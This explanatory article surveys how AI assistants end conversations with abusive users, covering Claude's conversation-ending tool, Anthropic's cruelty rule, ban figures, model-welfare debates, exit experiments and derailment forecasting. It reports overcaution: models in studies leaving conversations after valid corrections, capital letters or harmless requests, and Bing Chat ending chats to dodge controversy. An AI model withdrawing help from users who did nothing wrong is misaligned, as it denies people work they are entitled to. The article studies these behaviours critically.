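# When AI systems disengage from users predicted to be abusive

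## Forms of disengagement and the policies that allow them

AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini converse in ordinary language to answer questions, write text and code, or carry out tasks. Some users abuse them by insulting or threatening them, or by continuing to demand something after several refusals. Disengagement is any step an assistant takes to withdraw help from a user because of how the user behaves or is predicted to behave.

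Disengaging from users because they are predicted to be abusive is mostly a possibility so far. Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023 and Claude since 2025 have ended conversations because of what had already happened in them. But a company that can end a conversation after repeated insults could also end it before the first one, if it had a score that predicted insults. That score might be higher for some groups of people than for others who behave no worse. Judging whether that would be unfair requires some knowledge of what an assistant can withhold from a user today, and on what grounds.

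### From one refusal to a closed account

The forms run roughly from mild to severe as follows.

| Form | What the user loses | How the user can return |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing one request | The answer to that request | Rephrase it or ask for something else |
| Setting a boundary | Nothing yet, but further help now has a condition | Carry on without the conduct in question |
| Soft withdrawal | Some or all help for the moment | Meet the stated condition, or wait |
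| Hard disengagement in words | Help for the rest of the conversation, if the model keeps to its statement | The assistant offers no way; the user can still type, or start a new conversation |
| Closing the conversation | The ability to send messages in that thread | Open a new conversation; in Claude, also edit an earlier message |
| Rate limit or timed block | Some or all use of the service for a period | Wait |
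| Account suspension or termination | All use of the service through that account | Wait out a suspension, or appeal |

In a refusal, the assistant declines a particular request but considers the next one afresh. When it sets a boundary, the assistant keeps helping but states what behavior it will not go along with, such as the user's use of slurs. In a soft withdrawal, the assistant pauses or steps back without permanently ending help, and often states how the user can resume.

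There is also a quieter kind of soft withdrawal. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships*, call it distancing. The assistant switches to a more neutral, less conversational tone, or gives a disrespectful user only a basic level of help. Since nobody has to announce the change, a user might get thinner answers for weeks without learning that there was anything to return from. (The same paper uses "disengaging" for the refusal of particular requests, a much narrower sense than the one above.)

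Hard disengagement is an unconditional statement or action that ends help and offers no way to resume. A model that only states that the conversation is over still receives the user's next message and must reply, so a persistent user may persuade it to resume helping. Closing the thread in software prevents this.

Timed blocks are rarer, but at least one product has used them. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes Auren/Seren, a subscription app for personal growth that runs on Claude. The model can block a user for as long as it chooses, including permanently, though permanent blocks tend to follow only abuse or serious breaches of the terms of service.

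The order is rough because the effect depends on the person. A closed thread may delay a casual user by half a minute, while a rate limit of a few hours can make a programmer miss a deadline.

### How a message becomes a score

Before it disengages, a system needs some way to judge that abuse is occurring. One way is to use a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Engineers collect messages that people have labeled abusive or acceptable, then adjust the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A simple classifier converts a new message into a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight learned from the labeled examples, and adds up the results. It then converts the total into a hostility score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the message is to be abusive. Engineers can score a whole conversation in the same way, or a user if they keep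 a record of past conversations.

The system acts when a score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. It can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a user or conversation that the system flags as abusive but that was not abusive or, if the score is a forecast, would not have become abusive. For example, the system could easily flag a programmer who asks how to kill a parent process and all its children. A false negative is abuse that scores below the threshold.

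Lowering the threshold for flagging a conversation as abusive reduces false negatives but increases false positives. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 conversations are abusive. At a threshold of 0.9, the system flags 12 of the 20 abusive conversations and 5 of the 980 harmless ones, which gives 8 false negatives and a false positive rate (the share of non-abusive conversations flagged) of about 0.5%. At a threshold of 0.6, it might flag 18 of the abusive conversations and 60 of the harmless ones, a false positive rate of about 6%. The better threshold depends on how the system responds to flagged users, since 60 people who wrongly lose their accounts have much more to complain about than 60 who are politely asked to tone it down.

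A company can also have the language model follow written instructions to decide when to disengage, instead of using a score. The instructions describe how severe the abuse must be and what the model must try first, rather than setting a numerical threshold. The model can still disengage from users who aren't abusive or fail to disengage from users who are, but these mistakes are harder to count.

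### Bing Chat, 2023

Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine, could terminate conversations. Ensign and colleagues attribute the terminations to an automated classifier and to written instructions given to the model. One instruction was that the chatbot "must stop responding and end the conversation" if there was a confrontation or any stress or tension with the user. Another, which called the chatbot Sydney, was to "disengage gracefully" when it detected adversarial behavior.

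Tension is a very low threshold for ending a conversation. A user who twice points out a chatbot's error has arguably met it. Users complained that Bing Chat ended conversations too often, and Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial outputs. If so, a terminated conversation was weak evidence that the user had been abusive, since the user may only have approached a subject on which the model was likely to produce something embarrassing to the company.

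### Claude's conversation-ending ability, August 2025

Anthropic set a much higher threshold for disengagement. It announced in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) that the two models could end conversations in its consumer chat products in extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive interaction. Claude may do so only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed and no hope of a productive exchange remains, or when a user asks it to end the chat. Anthropic also directs Claude not to use the ability where users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

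The mechanism is a tool, a command that the model can issue and other software carries out. Ensign and colleagues report that the tool's instructions require Claude to give an explicit warning before using it, and forbid its use in mental health crises and in cases of potential suicide or violent harm. So Claude should keep the conversation open when someone in despair sends an angry message, provided it recognizes the despair.

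After Claude ends a conversation, the user cannot send more messages in that thread. The user's other conversations are unaffected, and they can start a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message in the ended conversation and continue from there, which Anthropic allows so that people do not lose long-running work. These options make the measure a weak deterrent, since a determined abuser can return within seconds, but they also limit the harm to users whose conversations are ended by mistake.

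"Abusive" here covers requests for harmful content as well as insults. In the tests that led to the feature, Anthropic saw what it called apparent distress in Claude Opus 4 when users sought such content. Its examples were requests for sexual material involving minors and for information that would enable large-scale violence. Many users whom the feature cuts off may never have been rude to the model.

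Anthropic expected that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature. That may well be right, but Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, points out that the company has published no figures on how often the feature is triggered. Researchers have measured how often models leave when given the chance in experiments, but that is not the same as how often the feature is triggered in actual use.

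### The rule against cruelty, November 2026

Until late 2026, the ability to end a chat had no matching rule for users. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8, announced one that took effect on November 12. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states the rule in a single line, in a list that also forbids bullying people and promoting self-harm: users may not "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models".

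CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the company reserves the rule for extreme cases in which users "repeatedly act cruelly toward our models, with no discernible purpose". Goa lists the exemptions as common forms of user frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research, so users may swear at Claude over broken code or write a torture scene. These exemptions come from the announcement, while the policy itself limits the rule only with the words "sustained" and "needless".

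Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) notes that Anthropic set no precise threshold for when repeated behavior becomes prohibited cruelty. Judging a user's purpose is probably harder, because a researcher who tests how a model responds to sustained abuse without saying so types much the same things as someone who is being cruel for fun. A person or model has to guess the purpose from the text.

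Anthropic's policy, as worded, allows it to terminate a user's access for cruelty toward its models. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, observes that the available wording does not explicitly mention bans for mistreating the models. That is true of the line about cruelty, but a general paragraph near the top of the policy covers every prohibition in it. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access". Suspicion is enough for Anthropic to act, but it must concern something the user has done.

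Anthropic can ban accounts, but users do not know how readily it will do so. Ending the conversation remains the primary means of enforcement, and Sood cites a reply on X in which Edwin of Claudedevs says the same. Tech Times UK, citing The Verge, reported in October that the company had not confirmed whether repeat offenders could face account bans.

Anthropic's rule also applies in more places than the conversation-ending feature that enforces it. The rule binds everyone who submits inputs to the company's models, including customers of other businesses whose products run on Claude. According to Tech Times UK, the feature applies on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Someone who torments a shop's Claude-based help desk therefore breaks the rule where the main remedy is unavailable. Either nothing happens to that person, the shop devises its own response, or Anthropic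 uses one of its heavier measures.

A business that did improvise would be subject to another clause of the same policy. Anthropic forbids its customers to use its models to score or rate individuals on their trustworthiness or social behavior without notifying them or getting their consent. Content moderation is exempt unless it serves one of the prohibited purposes. Scoring messages for abuse looks like ordinary moderation, but keeping a hostility score for a person across conversations looks much more like what the clause prohibits, though the policy does not address that exact case.

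### Account bans in numbers

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received about 52,000 appeals in the same period and overturned about 1,700 bans. The bans cover violations of any of the company's policies and terms at the time, including its restrictions on where people may use the service, but the rule against cruelty to Claude did not exist yet.

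The figures come to roughly one appeal for every 28 bans, so the appeal route is little used. About one appeal in 30 succeeds, but this 3% is not the error rate for bans, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned, and the figures don't show whether the bans that went unappealed were deserved. Banned users have few other options, since Anthropic also prohibits opening a new account to get around a ban, whereas a user whose conversation is closed is expected to start a new one.

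### Reasons for disengagement

People have defended disengagement on several grounds, and the grounds do not all support the same forms of it.

The simplest reason to disengage is to protect the service. If Ensign and colleagues are right, Bing Chat ended conversations to avoid showing controversial outputs. Engineers also build in ways to shut down an AI agent that has already failed at its task, which saves computing time. A company that disengages to protect its service isn't judging the user, so the weakness of this justification is that it can also permit cutting off someone who did nothing wrong.

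Anthropic's main reason for letting Claude end abusive conversations is model welfare, the idea that an AI system might have interests of its own that matter morally. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but it offers this ability as a precaution because abusive exchanges might harm the model and letting it end them affects users very little. As evidence, Anthropic cites the behavior of Claude Opus 4, which showed a strong preference against harmful tasks in testing and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations when it could. This behavior does not establish that the model feels anything. In April 2025, Kyle Fish, Anthropic's first dedicated AI welfare researcher, put the odds that Claude or another current model was conscious at roughly 15%, according to Goa.

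This kind of argument requires a probability that is more than negligible and a burden on the user that stays small. The burden is small if the user can reopen the thread by editing a message. Losing an account is a serious burden, so the argument supports a ban much less strongly than it supports closing a chat.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, rejects the premise. In a September 2026 essay that Goa quotes, he wrote that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer." He accused Anthropic of circular reasoning because it trains Claude on a founding document that treats Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain, and Claude then behaves as though the uncertainty were real. He also worries that a powerful system that believes it has rights may be impossible to control.

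The charge of circularity seriously weakens one kind of evidence, models' reports about themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, consistently gave itself a 15 to 20 percent chance of being conscious when asked, but its training makes it hard to know how much weight that estimate deserves. The charge weakens the argument from uncertainty less, since that argument could be made without self-reports. The worry about control seems harder for Anthropic to set aside because it challenges the claim that the precaution has few downsides.

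Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in *Claude's Right to Die?*, raise nearly the opposite objection. They take model welfare seriously and think that letting Claude end conversations may harm what Anthropic hopes to protect. They distinguish the model, which continues to exist whatever any user does, from an instance of it, which begins when a user starts a conversation. Simultaneous instances share no information, can compete, and can behave quite differently under different prompts, so Goldstein and Lederman conclude that beliefs and desires, if there are any, belong to instances. On this view, permanently ending a conversation ends an instance's life. They argue that there was no informed consent, because Anthropic gave instances this option without making clear what it might mean. They also argue that an instance does not survive when the user edits an earlier message, just as a person would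 not survive being wound back to their 2015 self.

The argument assumes that instances have welfare, so anyone who doubts this can ignore it. The two philosophers admit that it also raises a problem for ordinary users, who abandon chats all the time. They accept, though, that a paused conversation is more like dreamless sleep than death, provided someone later resumes it. By their reasoning, a soft withdrawal that lets the user resume the conversation is safer for the instance than a hard one. A user flagged by mistake would also prefer the soft withdrawal.

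Lange and colleagues, an ethicist in Munich and three researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, make a case for disengagement that does not depend on the model having interests. A friend who sees someone drinking too much, being cruel, or shouting at a waiter may object or pull back, and they think relationships with AI assistants need something similar. An assistant that stays equally warm whatever the user does may leave a user's self-destructive behavior unchecked or help the user hurt someone else. A person who abuses an assistant every day without consequence might also come to treat other people the same way.

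The argument about abuse of the assistant itself depends heavily on that last claim, which is also the least secure. Lange and colleagues say only that it may happen, describe the rationale for their graduated scheme as "normative rather than empirical", and ask for studies on when such responses should be used. The analogy with friendship is also limited. A friend knows the person and the history, while a general-purpose assistant has no settled role, which Lange and colleagues concede makes it difficult to say which norms of behavior apply and how strongly.

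They offer cautions about mistaken or unfair disengagement but don't work out what happens when a system gets it wrong. They say the response should be proportionate, starting with a cooler tone or gentle discouragement and escalating only for clear violations or repeated patterns. Sudden shifts may jar users, so a brief explanation helps where possible. Simplistic disengagement may be inappropriate in morally complex situations. They also say that thresholds must be sensitive to culture, because a show of impatience that is normal in one setting breaks the rules of another, and they want developers to consult vulnerable or marginalized users. They do not consider that a system might systematically misread one group of people.

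Lange and colleagues' definition of accountability is stricter than their cautions. They write that people can be held to account only for violations they are responsible for. This rules out holding users to account after a false positive, since there was no violation, or on a prediction, before any abuse has taken place. Lange and colleagues do allow an assistant to act on "patterns or cues suggesting norm-violating use" without proof of intent. That makes sense for judging what a user is doing now, but acting on what a user might do later would need some justification other than accountability.

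## How current assistants respond to abusive users

In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent eight models the same scripted insults in July 2026 and recorded the replies. A year earlier, Ensign and colleagues had offered models a way to leave ordinary conversations and counted how often the models used it. Both studies examined reactions to what a user had already written, and neither tested a model that acts on a prediction of abuse.

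### A script of rising abuse

Guey and colleagues' main conversations each had five user messages. The first was an ordinary request for help with coding, facts, planning or writing. The second expressed frustration, the third contained an insult, the fourth was personally abusive, and the fifth continued the abuse. The task stayed harmless throughout, so a model that stopped helping was not refusing a dangerous request.

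The researchers wrote eight scripts, two for each kind of task, and used each in both English and Chinese. Running each version three times gave 48 conversations per model. They added eight conversations per model in which the user stayed frustrated but never made personal insults, for a total of 448 conversations and 2,240 replies across all models. They reached the models through an API, which lets software send messages to a model without going through the consumer app. They gave the models no standing instructions, though the providers may have added some.

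They labeled several features of each reply separately, because a single "refused" label would have hidden most of what they wanted to see. A reply such as "I will leave the conversation here" counted as hard disengagement, or as soft withdrawal if it also invited the user to open a new conversation.

Three other labels could overlap with soft withdrawal and with each other. They marked replies that explicitly offered further help, did substantive work on a task, or set a boundary by addressing the user's tone. For example, "I can help, but I will not engage with insults" offers help and sets a boundary but does no work on the task.

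Three language models (GLM-5.2, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Kimi K2.6) judged every reply, and the majority decided each label. Each judge saw one user message and the reply to it, without the rest of the conversation or the name of the model that wrote the reply. The judges were unanimous about hard disengagement for 96.7% of replies. This figure overstates their reliability, because hard disengagement is rare and judges who always answered "no" would agree perfectly.

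The comparison with human coders is more informative. Two bilingual coders labeled 872 replies from six of the models. The judges matched them fairly well on hard disengagement, with an F1 score of 0.84, but less well on soft withdrawal, with scores of 0.64 to 0.68. (F1 has a maximum of 1 and falls when the judges miss cases or mark replies that don't qualify.) Two more coders, who labeled the late replies of the remaining two models, also agreed with each other less often about soft withdrawal. The counts of hard disengagement are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the counts of soft withdrawal are rougher.

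### Replies to the fifth message

By the fifth message, the same script was producing very different replies. The counts below are out of 48 for each model.

| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Offers further help | Does task-related work | Sets a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
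| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the differences between models in hard disengagement. Guey and colleagues shuffled the model labels within matched sets of conversations 100,000 times and never got a spread as large as the real one. Gemini also had the highest rate whichever script they removed and whichever judge they used. However, zero hard disengagements in 48 conversations is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% on these scripts.

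Models from the same company can also respond to abuse differently. GPT-5.5 never disengaged and kept working in 38 of its 48 replies, while OpenAI's other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, disengaged in 15 and kept working in 12. A business that switched its help desk from one to the other might change how it treats angry customers without intending to.

The two Claude models always offered further help, but they rarely did any work in the same reply. Someone who needs their code fixed in the next ten minutes gets little from an invitation to come back when they are calmer. Grok 4.5 did task-related work in 44 replies and objected to the user's tone in 36, so a model can do both at once. (The judges did not check whether the work was any good.)

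Gemini never set a boundary. When it ended a conversation, it typically used a short closure that did not mention the insults, such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here". The word "Understood" suggests that the model may have treated the abuse as an instruction to leave. If so, the exit was more compliance than objection, and it would be a mistake to count it as a response to mistreatment.

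### Timing and language

Almost all hard disengagement, in which the model declares an unconditional end to the conversation, came at the fifth and final turn. The judges found none in the first three turns, 4 cases in 384 replies at the fourth, and 62 in 384 at the fifth. The script continued after the four early cases, and the model disengaged hard again at the next turn in only one of them. This shows that announcing an end to a conversation only weakly commits a model to ending it.

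The models may have left late because the abuse had built up, or because the fifth message was worded differently from the first four. The design cannot separate these explanations. On the two scripts used with both abusive and merely frustrated users, models disengaged in 11 of 96 abusive conversations and 1 of 64 frustrated ones. This is mildly reassuring for people who are just annoyed, although the frustrated messages differed from the abusive ones in more than the insults.

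At the fifth turn, there were 30 hard disengagements in 192 English conversations and 32 in 192 Chinese ones. Although the totals were similar, some models disengaged more often in English and others in Chinese. These results cannot be used to judge whether the models treat different groups of people equally, because the scripts did not vary any sign of who the user was, such as a dialect, a disability or a name.

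Scripted abuse also cannot show how often real users are abusive, or how a real person would have reacted to the fourth reply. The researchers saw only text, not the other actions an app can take. Claude's zero is the clearest example, because Anthropic's consumer app, which the study did not test, gives Claude a tool for closing a thread. The researchers also settled their analysis after seeing the outcomes, and they describe it as exploratory. I don't expect this to overturn a gap between 0 and 24, but smaller differences in the table deserve less weight.

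### Three ways to offer an exit

Guey and colleagues' models had to come up with the idea of leaving themselves. Ensign and colleagues put the option in front of them, in three ways:

- A tool that the model could call if it preferred to switch to a new conversation.
- A code word, SWITCHCONVERSATION, that the model could write at any time for the same purpose.
- A question inserted after the model's reply, presented as a check on its well-being, which asked it to choose between one emoji for continuing and another for switching. The researchers then deleted the question and the answer.

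In each case the model was told that its choice would not affect the current conversation, so the experiment measured stated preferences more than decisions to end conversations. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, sometimes failed to account for this and called the tool repeatedly, 13 times in one case, before it stopped and wrote the story the user had asked for.

The conversations were real exchanges between people and OpenAI's older models, taken from two public collections, WildChat and ShareGPT. To save money, the researchers used a quarter of WildChat and three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered every user message in turn, given the earlier part of the transcript. If it left at any point, the whole conversation counted as an exit.

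Models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model, the collection of conversations and how the exit was offered. Two problems made these raw rates too high.

The models were continuing conversations that a different model had begun. In a separate test, the researchers found that another model's replies could raise the exit rate up to fourfold. They have no good explanation for the increase. GPT-4 often gave the same curt refusal, which seemed to make other models more likely to leave, but the more varied replies of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a similar effect.

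The inserted question also produced false exits. If a user had been asking for translations, the model might translate the question about leaving instead of answering it. If a user had asked for a summary and forgotten to attach the document, the model might mistake the question for the document. Of 8,319 cases in which Qwen favored leaving, 1,852 (22%) were errors of these kinds.

After both corrections, the estimate falls to between 0.06% and 7%. The top of this range is still more than a hundred times the bottom, and the range itself is uncertain because the fourfold inflation was the largest the researchers saw and the 22% came from one model on one collection. These rates cover all exits, and abuse was only one of many reasons for leaving. Models left 3,614 conversations over sexual or other explicit material. Another 728 were about fish dying from farts and probably all came from one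 user, so the number of exits can differ greatly from the number of users involved.

### Exits without abuse

Some exits are hard to defend on any of the usual grounds for disengagement. Qwen sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake. When asked why, it replied that ending the conversation would stop the user from relying on inaccurate information. Such explanations are unreliable evidence of what caused the exit, but the user would have lost the conversation for making a valid correction.

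Ensign and colleagues list other triggers for an exit, including writing in capital letters, mental health concerns, a discussion of writer's block, harmless role-play, and a request for a picture of a bee, sent to a model that could not draw. Unpleasant but normal bodily functions could also trigger an exit, and the researchers worry that this might make people ashamed of their own bodies. They estimate that in up to 13% of the real conversations, a model would leave without having refused any request. Because a model can exit without refusing, a company that has reduced mistaken refusals cannot assume it has also reduced mistaken exits.

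How the researchers posed the question also affected whether models left. They gave 59 neutral prompts to Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that had seemed inclined to leave almost any conversation. It chose to leave 59% of the time when the option to leave came first and 11% when the option to continue came first. A larger model that the same developer had trained on identical data did not behave this way. The small model is an extreme case, but other models also left different sets of conversations depending on how the exit was offered, so an engineer's wording could affect whether a model ends a particular user's conversation.

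These were small models, and the larger assistants of 2026 may make fewer such mistakes. The researchers also tested proprietary models on 1,630 single messages written for the test. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models and 2.2% for Anthropic's, compared with 3.9% for open-weight models. Most of the messages were harmful requests, and none came from a user who grew more hostile over time, so the result does not establish how the better models treat harmless or abusive people.

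A model's willingness to continue with a user can also differ from its judgment of whether the user is abusive. *Stated Preference for Interaction and Continued Engagement (SPICE)* (2025) describes a test of whether four small open-weight models were willing to engage again with friendly, abusive or unclear users. After abuse, Gemma 2 was willing in none of 40 trials and Llama 3.1 in 17 of 40. When asked, Llama identified the tone as abusive an estimated 98% of the time, more often than any of the other models. Gemma 3 was unwilling to engage again with unclear users in 21 of 40 trials, although it judged their tone abusive only about 2% of the time, so better detection of abuse would not have helped those users.

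### Exits in deployed products

We found no public figure for how often a deployed assistant ends conversations. The reports Anthropic publishes with new models come close to giving one for Claude but do not include it.

In May 2025, before launching Claude's ability to end conversations, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with 850 simulated users, played by another copy of Claude, and let the model end any conversation. It most often ended conversations involving requests for harmful content, privacy violations or sexual material, and least often ended those about coding, legal advice or explanations of concepts. Anthropic called these decisions "generally discerning", which seems a fair description of the overall pattern. But in its published example of an abusive user, Claude ended the chat after two insulting messages. The user was angry about an earlier answer that did not exist, and Claude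 invited them to start again but ended the conversation in the same reply. The rules Anthropic later gave Claude would not have allowed this, because they require several attempts at redirection.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how an automated tool graded the emotional tone of Claude's side in about 20,000 real conversations on Claude.ai. The tone was negative in 1.5% of them. Task failure accounted for 90.3% of those cases and abuse by the user for 8.1%, so abuse accounted for a negative tone in roughly one of every 800 conversations. That figure leaves out abuse that did not make Claude's tone negative, and it does not measure how many conversations Claude ended.

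Anthropic does publish counts for heavier measures, reporting 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the total for the previous six months. It also reports 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. Like the earlier figures, these cover every kind of policy violation. When Claude ends a chat, Anthropic also shows the user a feedback button, so the company could collect complaints about mistaken exits.

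If companies published exit rates, they would need to be compared carefully, because different models attract different users. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) compares 24 models on real English conversations, using an automated signal for harassment. The share of conversations in which the user harassed the model ranged from 0.54% for claude-1, an early Anthropic model, to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b. Most of that gap existed in the first message, before the model had done anything. Hostility in the first message varied about 36-fold between models, while hostility after a reply varied less than sevenfold. If claude-1 and fastchat-t5-3b each left half of the conversations in which they were harassed and no others, their exit rates would be 0.27% and 3.6%, even though they behaved identically.

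Guey and colleagues sent every model the same script, and the models still differed greatly in how readily they ended the chat. A log of ended chats is therefore a poor record of who was abusive. It could include people who corrected an error or typed in capitals, and it would miss anyone who abused a model that never ends chats. A system trained on such a log to forecast abuse would partly reflect which chats the original model tended to end.

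## Reacting to abuse and predicting it

A log of ended chats is only one thing a company could use to forecast abuse. An assistant might withdraw help on any of four grounds:

- Conduct: the user has already been abusive in this conversation.
- Trajectory: nobody has been abusive yet, but the conversation shows signs of heading that way.
- Record: the user was abusive on an earlier occasion.
- Resemblance: the user shares some trait, such as a way of writing, with other people who were abusive.

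An AI system is reacting to abuse when it disengages because of what a user has done, and predicting abuse when it disengages because of where the conversation seems to be heading or because the user resembles people who have been abusive. A user's record can support either, because a company may hold the user to account for what they did last year or treat it as evidence of what they will do next.

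### Three hard cases

A programmer who swears at a bug has not abused the assistant, because the target is the code, and Anthropic's rule against cruelty exempts such frustration. But a system that predicts abuse might still count the message against the programmer, because people who are swearing at their code may be more likely than most to swear at the assistant next. The exemption does little to protect frustrated users if the company also uses their frustration to predict abuse.

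Suppose a company banned a user last year. If the ban still holds and the user has come back under a new name, closing the new account enforces the old decision and requires no prediction. If the company has since lifted the ban, shutting the user out again needs a new justification, presumably that people who were abusive before tend to be abusive again. *I'll be back* (2021) offers some evidence for this. It compares tweets from accounts that Twitter suspended and later restored, and finds similar levels of disgust and similar overall sentiment before the suspension and after the return. But these results are averages, and they measure tone rather than rule-breaking. The reason for the ban also matters, since someone Anthropic banned for using Claude from an unsupported country has not shown any hostility.

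When a new user writes like banned users, it is harder to say whether a system that disengages is reacting to abuse or predicting it. The system could conclude from the similarity that this is one of the banned users, a claim about identity that the person can rebut, perhaps with a payment record. Or it could conclude only that this is the same sort of person. The new user can't rebut that, even though they haven't done anything, because they do write like the banned users.

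Predictions based on how a conversation is going also generalize from other people, since a model can only learn what trouble looks like from other people's conversations. But a user can change course in the next message, whereas their dialect or second-language phrasing will be present in every conversation. The difference between predicting from the conversation and predicting from how the user speaks becomes less clear if the model has learned to treat the dialect itself as a sign of trouble.

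### Grounds in current use

Anthropic's published rules are based mainly on users' conduct. Claude can close chats as a last resort, and the company can penalize suspected violations. Anthropic also makes limited use of a user's record when it bars people from returning through a different account. The assistants that Guey and colleagues tested also reacted to conduct, ending conversations only after insults.

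Social platforms make more use of a user's record. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes how Facebook treated users whose comments its software deleted for violence or incitement. First-time offenders got a warning, while users with one recent violation were also blocked from posting for 24 hours. A bad record increased the penalty for a new violation but did not trigger a penalty by itself.

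An AI company could go further by giving each user a risk score. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work that made similar predictions about which commenters in news discussions would later face sanctions from the community. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an AI company uses such a score. Anthropic writes that its safeguards team uses "detection and monitoring" to enforce its policy, which could mean anything from scanning single messages to keeping a running score for each person.

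### Forecasting derailment

Zhang and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether the opening of a conversation can predict how it will end. They studied the talk pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. With a classifier and crowd workers, they found conversations that began civilly and ended in a personal attack, which researchers call derailment. They paired each one with a conversation on the same page that stayed civil, for a total of 1,270 conversations. They then gave a program only the first comment and first reply from each conversation in a pair, and tested whether it could pick the one that would derail.

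Random guessing would be right half the time. A model that used politeness cues and the type of opening was right 61.6% of the time, and adding scores from an existing toxicity classifier raised that to 64.9%. People were right 72% of the time. Conversations that opened with a direct question, or with a sentence beginning "you", derailed more often than those that opened with a greeting, thanks or a hedge such as "it seems".

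Facts about the editors, such as how many edits they had made and whether they were anonymous, predicted derailment about as well as a coin toss. What the editors wrote predicted it better, although the test used only five crude features to describe the editors, so it was not thorough. When the future attacker spoke first, the other person's reply also tended to be more confrontational in the conversations that derailed. In a chat with an AI assistant, that other person is replaced by the assistant, so its own replies might raise the user's hostility score, for example when it fails at a task for the third time.

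After every comment, later models estimate the probability that the conversation will end in a personal attack, and they raise an alert if it exceeds a threshold. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 such models on conversations from ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. It counted a conversation as derailed if moderators had removed its last comment for rudeness or hostility. The best model, Gemma2 9B, was right 71.0% of the time. It caught 76.1% of the conversations that derailed, on average about four comments before the attack, but it also raised an alert in 34.2% of those that stayed civil. CRAFT, a pioneering model from 2019, was right 62.8% of the time and raised an alert in 55.5% of the civil conversations.

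*Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) examines why forecasting models raise so many false alarms. Nine volunteers played the forecasting task as a game, seeing one comment at a time. In the second round, they raised false alarms in 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for the best model on the same sample. Their overall accuracy was similar to the model's because they also missed more attacks. On average, the volunteers raised the alarm at lower levels of estimated tension than the model did, so they were not simply more reluctant. But they held off when they sensed that a tense moment would pass. Estimated tension fell immediately after 61% of the model's alarms and only 24% of the volunteers'.

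Kim and colleagues imitated this patience. When the forecaster was about to raise an alarm, a language model wrote ten possible next replies, and if more than seven looked calm, the system waited for another comment. The false positive rate fell from 34.3% to 26.7% and accuracy stayed at 70.9%, but the system also caught a smaller share of attacks, 68.4% instead of 76.1%.

All of these figures come from arguments between people. Researchers have begun to try forecasting in other settings, including the software site GitHub (*Toxicity Ahead*, 2025) and across domains with little training data (*Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, 2026). Conversations with an assistant may go quite differently, because retaliation is one of the main ways a quarrel escalates and an assistant normally doesn't retaliate.

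### Why most flagged users may be harmless

Half of the conversations in the test data derail, which makes forecasting look easier than it is. In real traffic, the base rate, or the share of all conversations that are abusive, is likely far lower. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 0.5% of 1,000,000 conversations with an assistant are abusive, and that a system catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. This system would be much better than any forecaster described above.

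- Abusive conversations flagged: 5,000 × 0.90 = 4,500
- Harmless conversations flagged: 995,000 × 0.01 = 9,950
- Precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are abusive: 4,500 ÷ (4,500 + 9,950) ≈ 31%

More than two-thirds of the flagged conversations are harmless, even though the system wrongly flags only 1% of harmless conversations. Harmless conversations are so common that this 1% outnumbers the abusive conversations the system catches. If 5% of conversations were abusive, the same system would have a precision of about 83%. To reach 80% precision at the original base rate, it would have to cut its false positive rate to about 0.11%.

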